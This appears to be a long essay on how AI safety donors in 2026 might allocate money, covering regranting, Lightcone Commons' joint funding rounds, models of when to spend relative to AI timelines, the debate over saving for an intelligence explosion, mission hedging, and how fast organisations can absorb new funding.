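Manifund wants to raise $2 million for 2026 and give regrantors $50,000 each. Its *Who we'd like as regrantors* (2026) lists taste, access to promising projects, and hustle as the qualities it wants. Several of these come from knowing everyone in a small field, so regrantors are likely to favour people they already know. Manifund's comment on Todd's post suggests regranting for donors who have no strong view about which organisations are best but trust the regrantors. These donors still have to decide whom to trust, but Manifund publishes every grant and the reasons for it, which gives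 them more information than a private fund does.

### The S-process and Lightcone Commons

Joint rounds are meant to let donors choose how much to delegate, and to whom. They grew out of the problem that two donors who like the same project will give it too much if each pays in full, and may leave it with nothing if each waits for the other.

SFF uses the S-process, named for "simulation" because its software lets participants try out many ways of delegating money before anybody commits. In the version used in late 2023, six evaluators advised two funders, Jaan Tallinn and the Future of Life Institute (Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2023). Each evaluator drew a curve for each application showing how valuable another dollar would be at every level of funding. An algorithm then went through the evaluators in turn, each time giving the next bit of money to the application where that evaluator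 thought it would be most valuable.

Lightcone Commons opened the method to other donors in July 2026. In Chen and Habryka, in *Austin and Oli on funding and incubating projects*, Habryka describes the aim as a system that takes less trust and doesn't require donors to build their own foundations. Anyone giving away at least $100,000 a year can join, provided Habryka trusts them to keep applicants' information private. A round goes as follows:

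1. Applicants describe what they are working on, what they would do with money, who is involved, and some practical details. Staff give each application a rating of one to five stars and sort it by subject.
2. Evaluators rank projects in a funding order. An evaluator might put the first $100,000 into one project, then split money between that project and another once they seem equally good, and so on down the list. They rank as if they were the only funder.
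3. Funders write their own funding orders. They can list projects, evaluators or a mixture. Listing an evaluator means handing that person part of the money, up to the point where the next evaluator's recommendations seem just as good.
4. The software combines the orders. When several participants want the same thing, they share its cost in proportion to their total budgets.
5. Funders look at the result and revise it. When one changes a budget or an order, all the others may respond, and the round ends only when everyone explicitly approves.
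6. Each funder locks in the allocation and promises to pay within two months. Lightcone permanently bars any funder who fails to pay, and tries to find a replacement for the affected projects.

Two funders might want to support the same project. Funder A has $6 million for the round and wants the project to receive $100,000. Funder B has $2 million and wants it to receive $150,000. They split the first $100,000 three to one, in proportion to their budgets, so Funder A pays $75,000 and Funder B pays $25,000. Funder B then pays the remaining $50,000 alone.

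| | Funder A | Funder B | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First $100,000 | $75,000 | $25,000 | $100,000 |
| Next $50,000 | $0 | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Fees at 5 percent | $3,750 | $3,750 | $7,500 |
| Cost to the funder | $78,750 | $78,750 | $157,500 |

The fees come on top of the grant. If both funders followed evaluators' recommendations, the evaluators would receive 2 percent, or $3,000, and the platform 3 percent, or $4,500. Funders who picked the project themselves would owe only the 3 percent, which covers final checks and payment, including contracts with recipients that aren't charities. Lightcone charges less to funders who give large amounts.

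The same rule applies to evaluators. If both funders wanted to give one evaluator $400,000 to direct, Funder A would supply $300,000 and Funder B $100,000. That evaluator would share the cost of popular projects with everyone else who wanted to fund them. Evaluators can therefore help fund more projects than their budgets alone would cover, and Habryka tells them to make their lists much longer than they expect to need.

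Sharing costs this way helps small donors who have unusual tastes. Andreas Stuhlmüller planned to bring about $100,000 to the first round, and Tallinn planned to bring $10 million. On a $100,000 project that only those two wanted, Stuhlmüller would pay about $1,000. A small donor therefore keeps nearly all of their budget for projects that the large donors don't want.

The rule can also reward dishonesty. Suppose Funder A pretends not to care about the project. Funder B still wants it to have $150,000 and now pays for all of it. The project gets the same amount, and Funder A has $75,000 more to spend elsewhere. Zvi concedes that people can game the system somewhat, but thinks everyone would notice, and credits SFF with shutting out those who try. That worked with a few funders who knew one another, but it will be harder on a platform with dozens of wealthy strangers.

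#### Early grants

Some projects need money before the next quarterly round. Funders can give chosen people budgets for immediate grants, much like those of Manifund's regrantors. If one of these people has already paid the project in the example $10,000, the first $10,000 the project wins in the next round goes back to that person's budget. The project receives the remaining $140,000, for the same total of $150,000.

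This reimbursement lets the early grantmaker insure a project against not being funded in the round. If the project wins nothing, the grantmaker doesn't get the money back, though funders can refund part of it when a project narrowly misses out, and can increase the budgets of people who chose well. This rewards early grantmakers for predicting what evaluators will like, which is useful if the evaluators are good but gives up some of the independence that makes regranting attractive.

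#### The work of donors and evaluators

Habryka estimates that a funder who brings a trusted evaluator could finish in two or three hours. Someone who doesn't know any of the evaluators should allow about 10 hours to read their work or watch their debates. Funders who want to pick projects themselves should allow 50 hours. The 10-hour option is probably the most useful for new donors, because they would have to judge a handful of people instead of hundreds of organisations.

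The evaluators do the remaining work, and they can easily become overloaded. In its 2026 round, SFF had more than 200 applications even after a first filter, and asked each evaluator for about 30 hours of work. That is less than nine minutes per application, without allowing any time for meetings or comparisons. Zvi sometimes spent several times as long and still thought the process was clearly breaking down, although new AI tools helped.

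Lightcone Commons drops several of SFF's requirements. Evaluators don't have to look at every application or attend meetings. An application no longer needs an early grant to compete on equal terms, though SFF's evaluators can already make exceptions to that rule. Habryka asks for at least 40 to 50 hours at the start and 20 to 30 in each round.

This reduces the work but leaves a risk that nobody qualified will read a given application. The staff's star ratings will probably influence which applications evaluators open first. One reader of the announcement asked whether the ratings would let Lightcone's staff direct the money by their own criteria, which seems a fair concern.

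The evaluators' pay is also a concern. An evaluator who directs $1 million earns $20,000, and earns more by persuading additional funders, whether or not the grants turn out well. Several evaluators lead organisations that seek donations in the same field, including Habryka, whose organisation has had trouble raising money. Funders can read most evaluations before they commit, which should help them notice favouritism, but a donor with 10 hours to spare won't notice every case.

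No funder or evaluator can block another's grant. Habryka wants people with very different views to share costs where they agree, without having to resolve their other disagreements. But a project that most evaluators consider harmful can still get money if one funder likes it. A committee would probably reject such a project, and Manifund could veto it.

#### The first round

Habryka expected the first round to give away $15 million to $25 million. The tentative commitments added up to about $24 million:

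- $10 million from Tallinn, on condition that others gave the same amount;
- about $5 million from Moskovitz, with another $5 million possible within the first year;
- at least $5 million from two anonymous donors;
- about $2 million each from the Long-Term Future Fund and the ARM Fund (short for AI Risk Mitigation);
- about $300,000 from Stuhlmüller and Timothy Telleen-Lawton together.

Tallinn and Moskovitz account for about 60 percent of this. If the anonymous donors are new to the field, they are the only real sign that the platform can attract the people Habryka built it for.

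Recommendations were due around October 23, 2026, and the next round should finish in January 2027. Lightcone does not appear to have published the first round's results by early December. A list of grants would show only that the system can distribute money. Judging its effect would also require knowing what the same donors would have funded without it.

Governments and companies also run joint rounds, using more conventional methods. The Alignment Project, led by the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), has £27 million from public agencies, companies and private funds to spend on research, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. Its first round drew more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The organisers shortlisted 101 and announced an initial 60 grants, or about one for every 13 applications.

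## Whether to spend now or wait

A donor who knows how to pick grants still has to decide how much to give this year. Giving now lets work start sooner. For example, a researcher who starts in 2027 can be training others by 2029. But the same money, if invested, may pay for much more work later, especially if it is in shares of AI companies and AI keeps improving.

In principle, the choice depends on the product of three numbers: how many times over the money will grow, how much good a later dollar does compared with a dollar today, and the chance that the donor will later be able and willing to spend it well. Waiting is better if the product is above one. Suppose the money will triple, a later dollar will do half as much good, and the donor has an 80 percent chance of spending it well. The product is 1.2, which slightly favours waiting, but in practice nearly all the inputs are guesses.

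### Why donors feel rushed

Many donors expect AI to take over AI research within a few years. Each generation of AI would then help build the next, and progress could speed up sharply, which people in the field call an intelligence explosion. Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, of the research group Forethought, argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that such AI could produce a century of technological progress in a few years. Societies would have to make decisions about new weapons, AI-enabled autocracy and the treatment of digital minds in quick succession, and many of their choices would be hard to reverse. Donors who want to influence those decisions want capable people and institutions in place beforehand.

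In 2026, forecasters brought forward their estimates of when this might start. In May, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark gave a probability above 60 percent that AI will be able to do AI research and development entirely on its own by the end of 2028, according to an Axios report relayed in X-Risk Daily's *Anthropic co-founder predicts 60%+ chance of fully automated AI R&D* (2026). The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, tracks an earlier step, when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median, the date by which he thinks that step is as likely as not, moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. His colleague Eli Lifland's median moved from early 2032 to mid-2030, according to AI Productivity's *AI Timeline Forecasters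 Just Moved Their Predictions 1.5 Years Closer* (2026). The group's next update brought the dates only slightly closer.

Kokotajlo and Lifland use the same model, but their forecasts differ by two years. Clark's forecast is bolder than either of theirs because automating all of AI research is harder than automating coding, but Clark also works for a company whose value depends on such expectations. Forecasts for more demanding milestones are later. At the start of 2026, Lifland's median for AI that outperforms the best human experts across the board was 2035.

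Many Anthropic employees' shares unlock by spring 2027, about a year before Kokotajlo's median forecast for the automation of coding. People disagree about whether donors should treat that forecast date as a deadline for spending.

### Dickens's model

Michael Dickens built a small mathematical model in *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* to test the intuition that donors should spend faster if artificial general intelligence (AGI, AI that can do roughly everything people can) is near.

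In the model, all AI safety donors act as one. They start with a fixed amount of capital, decide once a decade how much of it to spend on safety research, and invest the rest. AGI arrives at an unknown date. If the donors have paid for enough research by then, humanity survives and they can spend whatever money is left on other good things. If they haven't, everyone dies. The six inputs are:

- the starting capital;
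- the rate of return on investments;
- the median and the standard deviation of the research spending needed to make AGI safe;
- the median and the standard deviation of the date of AGI.

The donors choose the spending schedule that makes the following sum, taken over all the decades in which AGI might arrive, as large as possible:

chance that AGI arrives in that decade × chance that the research done by then is enough × logarithm of the money left

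Dickens draws both unknowns from log-normal distributions, which have a long upper tail. If the median time to AGI is 30 years, for instance, AGI might still take 300.

Dickens found that donors should spend faster if AGI is likely to arrive sooner. If the median date is around 2050, as surveys suggested, the best schedule starts spending within a few decades of that date, peaks at about 3 percent of capital a year, and falls off afterwards if AGI still hasn't arrived. If the median is a century away, donors should spend nothing for 50 years and then about 1 percent a year. If it is ten years away, the most urgent case Dickens describes, they should spend 5 percent a year for a decade and 1 to 2 percent after that.

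The ceiling is low in large part because the logarithm at the end of the formula gives leftover money a value of its own. In an earlier draft Dickens gave it none, and the best schedule spent a much larger share of the budget each decade, sometimes all of it. Dickens dropped that version because it made the question trivial, since donors should obviously buy a lot of AI safety research if their money can buy nothing else. Valuing leftover money is reasonable for someone who also cares about, say, global health. But a donor who thinks that preventing extinction matters far more than anything the leftover money could buy holds a view closer to the earlier draft's assumption, and shouldn't treat 5 percent as a limit.

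Dickens also assumes that money turns into research instantly, at any scale. This makes waiting look better than it is, because donors in the model can hold back until AGI is close and then fund all the research at once. When a reader asked what would happen if labour were the scarce resource instead, Dickens reran the model with a field that had 1 percent of the workers it needed and could grow by 20 percent a year. The best plan was to put all effort into recruiting and training until 2050, then move about 30 percent of each decade's labour into research. Dickens wasn't sure this version was right, but it suggests that waiting to fund research can still mean spending heavily on growing the field.

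### Cook and Corlouer's model

Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, reached a much higher figure. They also treat the field as a single funder, but one that can buy both research and influence. Research covers technical knowledge, skilled researchers and safe AI models. Influence is how much control the field has over how AGI gets built, through personal connections or policy. Both build up with spending and erode over time.

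Let M be the funder's money, R the stock of research and I the stock of influence, with *a* and *b* the yearly spending on research and influence. With Cook's default numbers filled in, the yearly changes are:

- Money: dM/dt = rM − a − b
- Research: dR/dt = a^0.3 − 0.03R
- Influence: dI/dt = b^0.2 × I^0.3 × c − 0.25I

The exponents on *a* and *b* express diminishing returns. If the funder doubles spending in a given year, that spending adds only 1.23 times as much research (2^0.3) or 1.15 times as much influence. The stock of research shrinks by 3 percent a year. Influence has a half-life of about 2.8 years, because the companies the field has influence over may fall behind others. The factor I^0.3 means that influence makes further influence cheaper, as a good reputation does. The factor *c* shrinks as more people compete to influence AI, which makes influence more expensive. Cook set it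 at 1 for 2015 and 0.6 for 2022, with an eventual floor of 0.02, where influence costs 50 times what it did in 2015. Money grows at a rate *r* that starts at 20 percent a year and settles at 8.5 percent.

Research and influence combine into a single number, preparedness, and more of one can partly make up for less of the other. The chance that AGI goes well is an S-shaped function of preparedness, so extra work helps little when preparedness is very low, a lot in the middle, and little again once success is nearly certain. The funder maximises the chance of success averaged over the possible arrival dates of AGI, discounted by 2 percent a year because other catastrophes might make the work pointless.

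The table gives the best average annual spending for 2022 to 2030, as a percentage of capital. Difficulty here means the chance that AGI would have gone well had it arrived in 2022, which is 25 percent in the easy case, 10 percent in the medium case and 4 percent in the hard case.

| Difficulty | AGI median 2030 | AGI median 2040 | AGI median 2050 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Easy | 25 | 18 | 15 |
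| Medium | 30 | 12 | 10 |
| Hard | 35 | 8 | 5 to 6.5 |

They estimated that the field was then spending at most 3 percent. The best schedule scored 39 percent higher than a constant 4 percent a year in the medium case with a median AGI date of 2030, but only 1.6 percent higher in the hard case with a median of 2050. Bad timing therefore matters mainly when AGI is near.

The model's roughly 40 inputs are shaky. Cook admits to spending at least five minutes thinking about each, "sometimes no more". A month after publication, Cook added a simulation that drew nearly all the inputs at random from plausible ranges, to find a spending rate that does reasonably well across those ranges. The best constant rate was 4 to 6 percent a year. If the rate could change once, in 2030, the best rates were about 8 percent before and 6 percent after. These results come from few samples, but they are far below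 35 percent and are probably the better guide for a donor who doesn't trust any particular forecast.

### Why the models disagree, and what has changed

The main difference is what the donors want. Cook and Corlouer give no value to money left over after AGI, as Dickens's discarded draft did. They also penalise delay in ways that Dickens doesn't. Returns diminish within each year, so ten years of moderate spending buy far more research than one year of heavy spending. The funder therefore can't save everything for a final push. Influence also gets more expensive every year.

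The rates are also closer than they look, because a spending rate means little without the fund's growth rate. For example, a fund that earns 20 percent a year and spends 12 percent is still growing.

Several inputs are now badly out of date. Dickens's main case uses a 2050 median, and Cook took a 2040 median from the forecasting site Metaculus. Both are later than the dates people like Kokotajlo and Lifland now give. A 2030 median was eight years away when Cook and Corlouer published. Eight years from now is the end of 2034, so a donor who accepts the 2026 forecasts has a timeline as short as the one in the left-hand column of their table, or shorter.

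Their estimate of the money was wrong within weeks. They credited the effective altruism movement with $32.3 billion, assumed that roughly 15 percent of its funding would go to AI risk, and started the model at $4 billion. Sam Bankman-Fried accounted for $17 billion of the total, and FTX, the company he founded, collapsed the following month. Donors have since added far more than was lost. AI donors now hold for charity or have pledged $400 billion, and 15 percent of that would be $60 billion. A quarter of the $60 billion, spent in one year, would be $15 billion. That is about eight times the 2026 total for AI safety, and organisations could not hire fast enough to use it.

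The model also fits this new money poorly. It assumes that capital grows smoothly in proportion to what the funder already has, whereas most growth has come from new donors with large fortunes. Cook and Corlouer knew this and tried adding a steady flow of new funders, which they doubted would change the results much. But a steady flow poorly approximates a company going public and making thousands of employees rich at once. And because the model has a single funder, it can't represent what one donor should do when many others are about to start giving, which is the main question in the 2026 debate.

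### MacAskill's case for waiting

MacAskill argues that large donors should keep most of their money invested until the intelligence explosion and spend it during the explosion. He makes this argument in Forethought's *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, a podcast conversation with his colleague Tom Davidson about early-stage research.

Part of the case for waiting rests on investment returns. MacAskill thinks that markets haven't priced in transformative AI, and that a donor who takes it seriously should expect money to grow 10 to 100 times. At tenfold growth, waiting does more good even if a later dollar does only a fifth as much good as a dollar today.

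Returns like that are much easier to imagine for an early investor than for someone buying now. Anthropic would have to be worth $15 trillion for its shares to grow tenfold from their listing price, and $150 trillion, more than the world produces in a year, for them to grow hundredfold. An intelligence explosion might make the economy large enough for that. But a commenter on Manifund's reply to MacAskill pointed out that if huge returns were so easy to foresee, more people would already have bought the shares and pushed up the price.

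MacAskill's other main argument is that money will buy more once AI can fully substitute for human workers. Charities grow slowly today because they have to find, train and manage people. With AI, a donor could pay for as many equally skilled workers as the budget allows, without recruiting anyone. Donors could direct these AI researchers to work that would otherwise lag behind, such as defences against pandemics, information security and interpretability (the study of what goes on inside AI models), as well as armchair subjects like population ethics. MacAskill calls this differential intellectual development. He expects prices to shift so fast that donors who adapt sooner than large institutions will find "crazy philanthropic bargains".

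MacAskill differs most from Cook and Corlouer on this point. Their model can include a "fire alarm", a last period in which everyone knows that AGI is close and the funder can spend quickly. They assumed that doubling spending during that period would yield only about 3.5 percent more research (2^0.05). They expected panic, closed laboratories and few researchers with access to the systems that matter. MacAskill expects nearly the opposite. Both could be partly right, because AI labour may be plentiful while access to the most advanced models is not. AI companies might also want most computing power for themselves, which would make AI labour expensive for a charity just when it became useful.

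MacAskill still sees good opportunities to give now, worth perhaps hundreds of millions of dollars a year, and thinks the best use of money is often to prepare to give more, and faster, during the explosion. He also thinks the case for waiting is much weaker for small donors. This fits the rest of the argument, because a donor with $50,000 can give it all to the best projects available today, whereas $5 billion is more than those projects can absorb.

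MacAskill notes that the whole argument might fail if giving money away well depends on real-world learning that has to happen step by step, because no amount of AI labour could speed it up. A donor who waited would then reach the crucial period with an enormous fortune and no experience of using one. Political work, and anything else that depends on trust between people, seems quite likely to require this kind of learning. It is less of a worry for mathematics or computer security, where an AI researcher can often check its own results.

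### Manifund's reply

MacAskill estimated in a draft that a large donor might want to give 5 percent of their current philanthropic budget by the end of 2029. Manifund, a regranting organisation, argues for 30 to 50 percent in *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*.

If unspent money grows tenfold, the bottom of MacAskill's range, a donor with $1 billion who follows his plan would spend $50 million by the end of 2029 and have $9.5 billion afterwards. A donor who spends 40 percent instead, the middle of Manifund's range, would spend $400 million by then and have $6 billion afterwards. So even on Manifund's plan, the donor keeps most of the benefit of the boom. The dispute is over whether an extra $350 million before 2030 does more good than an extra $3.5 billion later.

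Manifund thinks it is better to give now, mainly because other donors' money will grow too. Most people who believe in an intelligence explosion already hold AI shares, and many of them have promised to give but can't sell yet. In Manifund's example, a donor who gives $1 billion this year provides half of all the funding. If the donor waits until the $1 billion has grown to $10 billion, the $100 billion a year that other donors are waiting to give will also have grown tenfold, to $1 trillion a year, and the donor's $10 billion will be 1 percent of that.

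If impact is proportional to a donor's share of total funding, as the example assumes, waiting makes the gift 50 times less effective. The donor's share falls from 50 percent to 1 percent entirely because other donors gain access to their money. The tenfold growth doesn't affect the share, because it applies to everyone. Without it, the donor would have $1 billion in a pool of $100 billion, which is also 1 percent.

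The size of the pool is questionable, because $1 billion is about half of this year's AI safety funding, while $100 billion a year is the top of Ransohoff's range for giving by AI donors to every cause. A fairer comparison would count only AI safety money in both years. Suppose AI safety gets $6 billion of the new donors' $20 billion a year, and that amount grows tenfold to $60 billion. The donor's $10 billion would then be 14 percent of the combined total, and the loss from waiting would be a factor of 3.5 instead of 50.

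The share rule can't be literally right, because shares always add up to 100 percent, so a year with $1 trillion of funding would achieve no more than a year with $2 billion. Under a more sensible version, each doubling of total funding adds the same amount of good. An extra dollar is then worth half as much when the total is twice as large, which leads to nearly the same advice. Cook and Corlouer's results roughly fit this version. When they raised the funder's starting money from a tenth of its default level to the full amount, the score rose from 0.09 to 0.32, and a further tenfold increase raised it to 0.67.

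If returns diminish less sharply than that, waiting looks better. The table shows the good the donor does by waiting for tenfold growth as a multiple of the good done by giving $1 billion now, alongside $1 billion from others.

| How results respond to total spending | Others give $990 billion later | Others give $60 billion later |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Impact equals the donor's share | 0.02 | 0.29 |
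| Doubling the spending gives 1.23 times the results | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| Doubling the spending gives 1.41 times the results | 0.38 | 1.50 |

The second row uses Cook's exponent for research. Giving now is better in five of the six cases, though in two of those by a factor of three or less. The table leaves out any gain from AI labour, which would raise every figure. So Manifund's conclusion is fairly robust if the new donors put a lot of money into the field. If most of their money goes to other causes or stays in their accounts, there is still a good case for waiting.

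Manifund has other arguments for giving early that don't depend on shares. New organisations need years to work out what to do and to earn trust, and donors need practice making grants and learning from the results. MacAskill agrees that money which creates later opportunities is often the best spent, but Manifund replies that ordinary grants to good projects have much the same effect. Manifund also thinks there is more to fund today than MacAskill allows, and cites the $20 billion it expects people to spend on the 2026 US elections. That example shows only that a donor can spend hundreds of millions quickly, and donor-advised funds can't pay for campaigns. Manifund also suggests giving $100 million to its own regranting programme.

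Its most serious objection is that donors who wait until AI can do everything, and then give it hundreds of billions of dollars to make AI safe, may be trusting the very systems whose safety is in doubt. Manifund would rather scale up the use of AI while people can still control it. MacAskill's plan works only if, at the crucial time, AI is both capable enough to replace researchers and safe enough to rely on. A donor who thinks AI probably won't be safe enough by then has little reason to save.

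A commenter on *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion* quotes Zvi's argument that donors who expect an intelligence explosion soon should spend as quickly as possible to make it go well. Zvi expects that afterwards people will be dead or will have lost, or they will be winning, in which case money will be plentiful and the best chances to influence events will have passed.

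Part of this disagreement is about aims. Zvi mainly wants to prevent catastrophe, and money that arrives after a catastrophe can't prevent it. MacAskill thinks some futures in which humanity survives are far better than others. He worries, among other things, that a few powerful people might keep the best AI advice on health, money and strategy for themselves. Donors could still help address that problem during and after the explosion. Donors who share Zvi's aim should weight their giving towards the next few years, even if they accept all of MacAskill's claims about returns.

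### Kaufman's argument from future donors

Jeff Kaufman, who works on an early-warning system for engineered pandemics, made a smaller-scale version of the crowding argument eight months before Manifund did. In *Front-Load Giving Because of Anthropic Donors?* (2025), Kaufman imagines a charity that will receive $1 million from other people this year and $10 million next year. A donor with $200,000 could give it all now, bringing the totals to $1.2 million this year and $10 million next year, or split it evenly, bringing them to $1.1 million and $10.1 million. The second $100,000 would increase the charity's funding by 9 percent if given this year, but by only 1 percent if given next year.

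The example requires only that a charity's funding is about to jump. It doesn't depend on Manifund's trillion-dollar pool or on any view about AI returns over many years. A gift made just before the jump can also help the charity prepare for it. Kaufman regrets not giving more to 80,000 Hours before the field's largest funder began supporting it.

Kaufman listed three things that could go wrong: Anthropic might fail, its listing might take a long time, or its employees might want to fund other things. The first two are no longer concerns, at least for now. When Kaufman wrote, a prediction market expected the listing around June 2027, and people were talking of a value of $300 billion. Anthropic listed in November 2026 at five times that value. The jump in funding is therefore coming sooner than Kaufman assumed, and may be larger. The special reason to hurry will also fade sooner, because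 once employees can give freely, this year's funding will no longer be so much smaller than next year's.

The argument for giving early depends on the cause, because it is still uncertain what the employees will fund. They will probably support technical safety research, so donors to that field have good reason to give before spring 2027. They are much less likely to fund campaigns to halt AI development, so those campaigns may be as short of money in 2028 as they are now. Large funders could also weaken the argument by spending sooner, until a dollar does about as much good later as it does now. Coefficient Giving's AI safety grants are expected to rise in 2026, which would have some of this effect whatever the reason for the rise.

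Kaufman acted on the argument. In *Donating 80% While It Still Counts* (2026), he reports that he and his wife, Julia, had given half their income since 2014 but drew on savings to give 81 percent, about $142,000, in 2025. Another reason was that personal savings may soon matter less. Kaufman sees roughly three futures: things go very badly and savings are useless, things go very well and everyone is rich, or AI turns out not to be a big deal. He thinks savings would make their lives better only in the third.

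Kaufman roughly estimates a 45 percent chance that the world won't have changed substantially by 2028. That is a high probability for the one future in which savings matter. He and his wife could take the risk because they had about $1 million to fall back on after paying off their house. His reasoning also doesn't apply to MacAskill's donors, who are choosing between giving now and giving later, not between giving and retiring.

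### Mission hedging

Some donors hold AI shares as a form of mission hedging, which means holding investments that gain value when donations are needed most. If fast AI progress makes the world more dangerous and also makes AI shares rise, these donors will have extra money when it is most useful. This reason would apply even if AI shares did no better than other shares on average.

Suppose fast and slow AI progress are equally likely. A broad share fund grows to 1.5 times its starting value either way. AI shares grow to 2.5 times their starting value if progress is fast and lose half of it if progress is slow, so on average they also grow to 1.5 times their starting value.

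| Investment | Good done if a dollar is worth 3 under fast progress and 1 under slow | Good done if a dollar is worth 1 under fast progress and 3 under slow |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Broad share fund | 3 | 3 |
| AI shares | 4 | 2 |

If needs follow the pattern in the first column, AI shares do a third more good for the same average return. The second column shows the result if that pattern is reversed, which it may well be. An AI boom would enrich every donor with AI shares at once, so the next dollar would add little, whereas a crash in AI shares would cut the whole field's income and each remaining dollar would do much more good. Almost all the large donors already own AI shares, so a new donor who wants to be useful when others can't be has a reason to hold something else. Manifund relies on the same crowding effect when it says that total giving will grow even faster than AI investments.

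For Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic, mission hedging means investing in AI and spending the proceeds on AI safety. He argues that his giving rises and falls with his wealth, and that it is more needed in worlds where AI progresses faster. He concedes that shares in private companies are hard to sell, so the plan doesn't work well if AGI comes very soon, which is the situation it was meant for. Anthropic's listing removes much of that problem for its shareholders once their lock-ups end.

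The obvious objection to investing in AI is that it speeds up the danger. Tallinn answers that prominent founders have no trouble raising money, and that Anthropic would probably have raised it from venture capital firms if he had stayed out. This is plausible for Anthropic, though he accepts that the criticism is fair when one considers the effect of everyone in his position following the same policy. Money invested directly in a young company helps it grow. Buying listed shares from another investor gives the company no money directly, although strong demand for the shares makes it easier to raise money and to attract staff with stock. An employee who delays selling shares has an even smaller effect.

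Tallinn had a more ambitious aim when he put more than $100 million into over 100 startups, including Anthropic and DeepMind. He told Semafor in 2023 (*The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI's hottest startups*) that he had hoped to steer the technology towards safety and to "displace money that doesn't care". By then he thought the plan had failed, because people who were worried in private avoided acting on their concerns in public. His experience is evidence against buying shares to influence a company, but it has little bearing on holding them as a hedge, which can succeed even if the company ignores its shareholders.

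### Changes in the donor's values

A donor who waits also has to trust the person who will eventually control the money. People's values drift, and during a long boom they will have many occasions to postpone giving in favor of a larger house or a political career.

Drift matters more the longer donors wait and the less their money grows meanwhile. Suppose a donor has a 10 percent chance each year of losing interest for good. After three years, the chance of still caring is 73 percent, so with tenfold growth the expected amount for charity is 7.3 times the original. After 20 years at an ordinary 7 percent return, the money has nearly quadrupled, but the chance of still caring has fallen to 12 percent, so the expected amount is less than half the original. Drift is therefore a weak objection to MacAskill's plan if he is right about the returns and the dates, but a strong one if AI progress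 stalls and a three-year wait turns into twenty.

MacAskill suggests that donors address this problem by binding themselves, for example by irrevocably handing control of the money to independent foundations with a written constitution. A donor-advised fund binds donors less, because they can still change which charity gets the money. But the case for waiting assumes that donors will know much more in 2030 than they do now, and a foundation with a strict constitution written in 2026 may not be able to use what they learn.

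### Which timeline a donor should plan for

Even donors who think AGI will probably come soon might do more good by preparing for it to come later. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage*, a rough research note from January 2026, compares the leverage of three scenarios, in which AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. A scenario's leverage is the good that a given effort would do if that scenario came true.

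The note concludes that researchers and policy experts who can start at once have the most leverage in preventing AI takeover if timelines are shorter, while funders have the most if timelines are closer to 2035. If AI research is automated by 2027, talent will be scarcer than money, and a donor will struggle to find projects that can use tens of billions of dollars in time. By 2035, organisations will have had years to grow, and a slower intelligence explosion might allow a long period in which donors can pay for human-level AI systems to do research under human control.

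Preventing a takeover is also worth more if the world that survives is a good one. Two Forethought researchers each estimated four probabilities for every scenario: that no tiny group seizes power, that no other catastrophe strikes, that people with good enough values are in charge, and that those people don't then go wrong through hasty or corrupted thinking. Multiplying these gave one researcher 0.21 for a 2027 transition and 0.27 for a 2035 transition. The other got 0.044 and 0.068. Both rated the future after the later transition higher, by 29 and 54 percent, but they warn that on a different day they might easily have ranked the scenarios the other way.

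The note deliberately leaves out how likely each scenario is, so donors have to account for that themselves. A donor who thinks the 2027 scenario is twice as likely as the 2035 one should still plan for 2035 if their money would reduce the risk of takeover about 1.3 to 1.6 times as much in the 2035 scenario. That is easy to believe for a large donor, because a billion dollars could accomplish little in one year.

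Donors planning for 2035 still have reason to give earlier, because organisations need the intervening years to grow. A donor who gave away a ninth of today's fortune each year from 2027 to 2035 would have given away a third of it by the end of 2029. That share is within Manifund's range and more than six times MacAskill's 5 percent.

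## How quickly organisations can put new money to use

Absorptive capacity is the amount of new money that organisations can use in a given time without a large fall in quality. It can grow, because an organisation with 40 good staff can hire and train more people than one with five. Funders expect to give about $1.8 billion to AI safety work in 2026, and the new donors may multiply that within a few years, so how fast absorptive capacity grows matters a great deal.

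An essay on the blog The Counterfactual, written for a 2026 competition on how to spend AI fortunes, says a few thousand people work on AI risk. Employing 3,000 people at $300,000 each would cost $900 million a year, half of what funders already plan to give this year. The comparison is loose because AI companies and governments employ many of these people, grants often cover several years, and some of the money buys computing power. Even so, tripling the money clearly won't triple the research by next year.

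### What limits growth

Founders are probably the scarcest input. Resolution, an alignment research nonprofit launched in 2026, named the shortage of experienced researchers for founding teams as one of the bottlenecks to spending money in the field. Pathways AI's *Thoughts on the OpenAI Foundation* says that a funder who wanted to start many organisations would also need a talented general manager for each area of work.

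Organisations that survive their first year need people who can run them. According to the Counterfactual essay, nearly all the field's fellowships train researchers. The Generator Residency, the first programme for operations managers, recruiters, communicators and fundraisers, planned to take only 15 to 30 people in summer 2026.

Experienced researchers are scarce too, and training new ones takes up their time. Resolution doesn't plan to hire people who still need a lot of mentoring, which should help it grow quickly but leaves that mentoring to others.

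Organisations can spend a lot of money on computing power, and buying it is easier than hiring people. However, AI companies hold back some of their best models for long periods, and Resolution expects them to share these models only with outside groups that have invested in security, which is hard for a small nonprofit to afford.

A new group also needs a legal entity, a payroll and either charitable status or a host charity that already has it. Using a host is usually quicker. Fast Grants, a pandemic research programme, launched about ten days after its founders had the idea, partly because it ran inside George Mason University's Mercatus Center. The Center charged less than 3 percent for overheads.

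Finally, somebody has to find and check these projects. Luke Muehlhauser of Coefficient Giving argues in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* that dozens of philanthropists hope to spend tens of billions of dollars within several years, but most of the money is waiting on a tiny number of advisers. Muehlhauser expects a new AI grantmaker there to move more than $30 million in the first year, and plausibly more than $100 million. These figures come from a job advertisement, so they may be overestimates.

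### Dollars per employee

The table divides each funder's AI safety grants by its AI safety staff in August 2026.

| Funder | Staff | 2025 grants per employee, $ million | Expected 2026 grants per employee, $ million |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coefficient Giving | 70 | 5.7 | 14.3 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 13 | 4.6 | 26.9 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 2 | 0 | 125 |
| Macroscopic Ventures | 8 | 3.8 | 12.5 |
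| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 8 | 4.4 | 3.8 |
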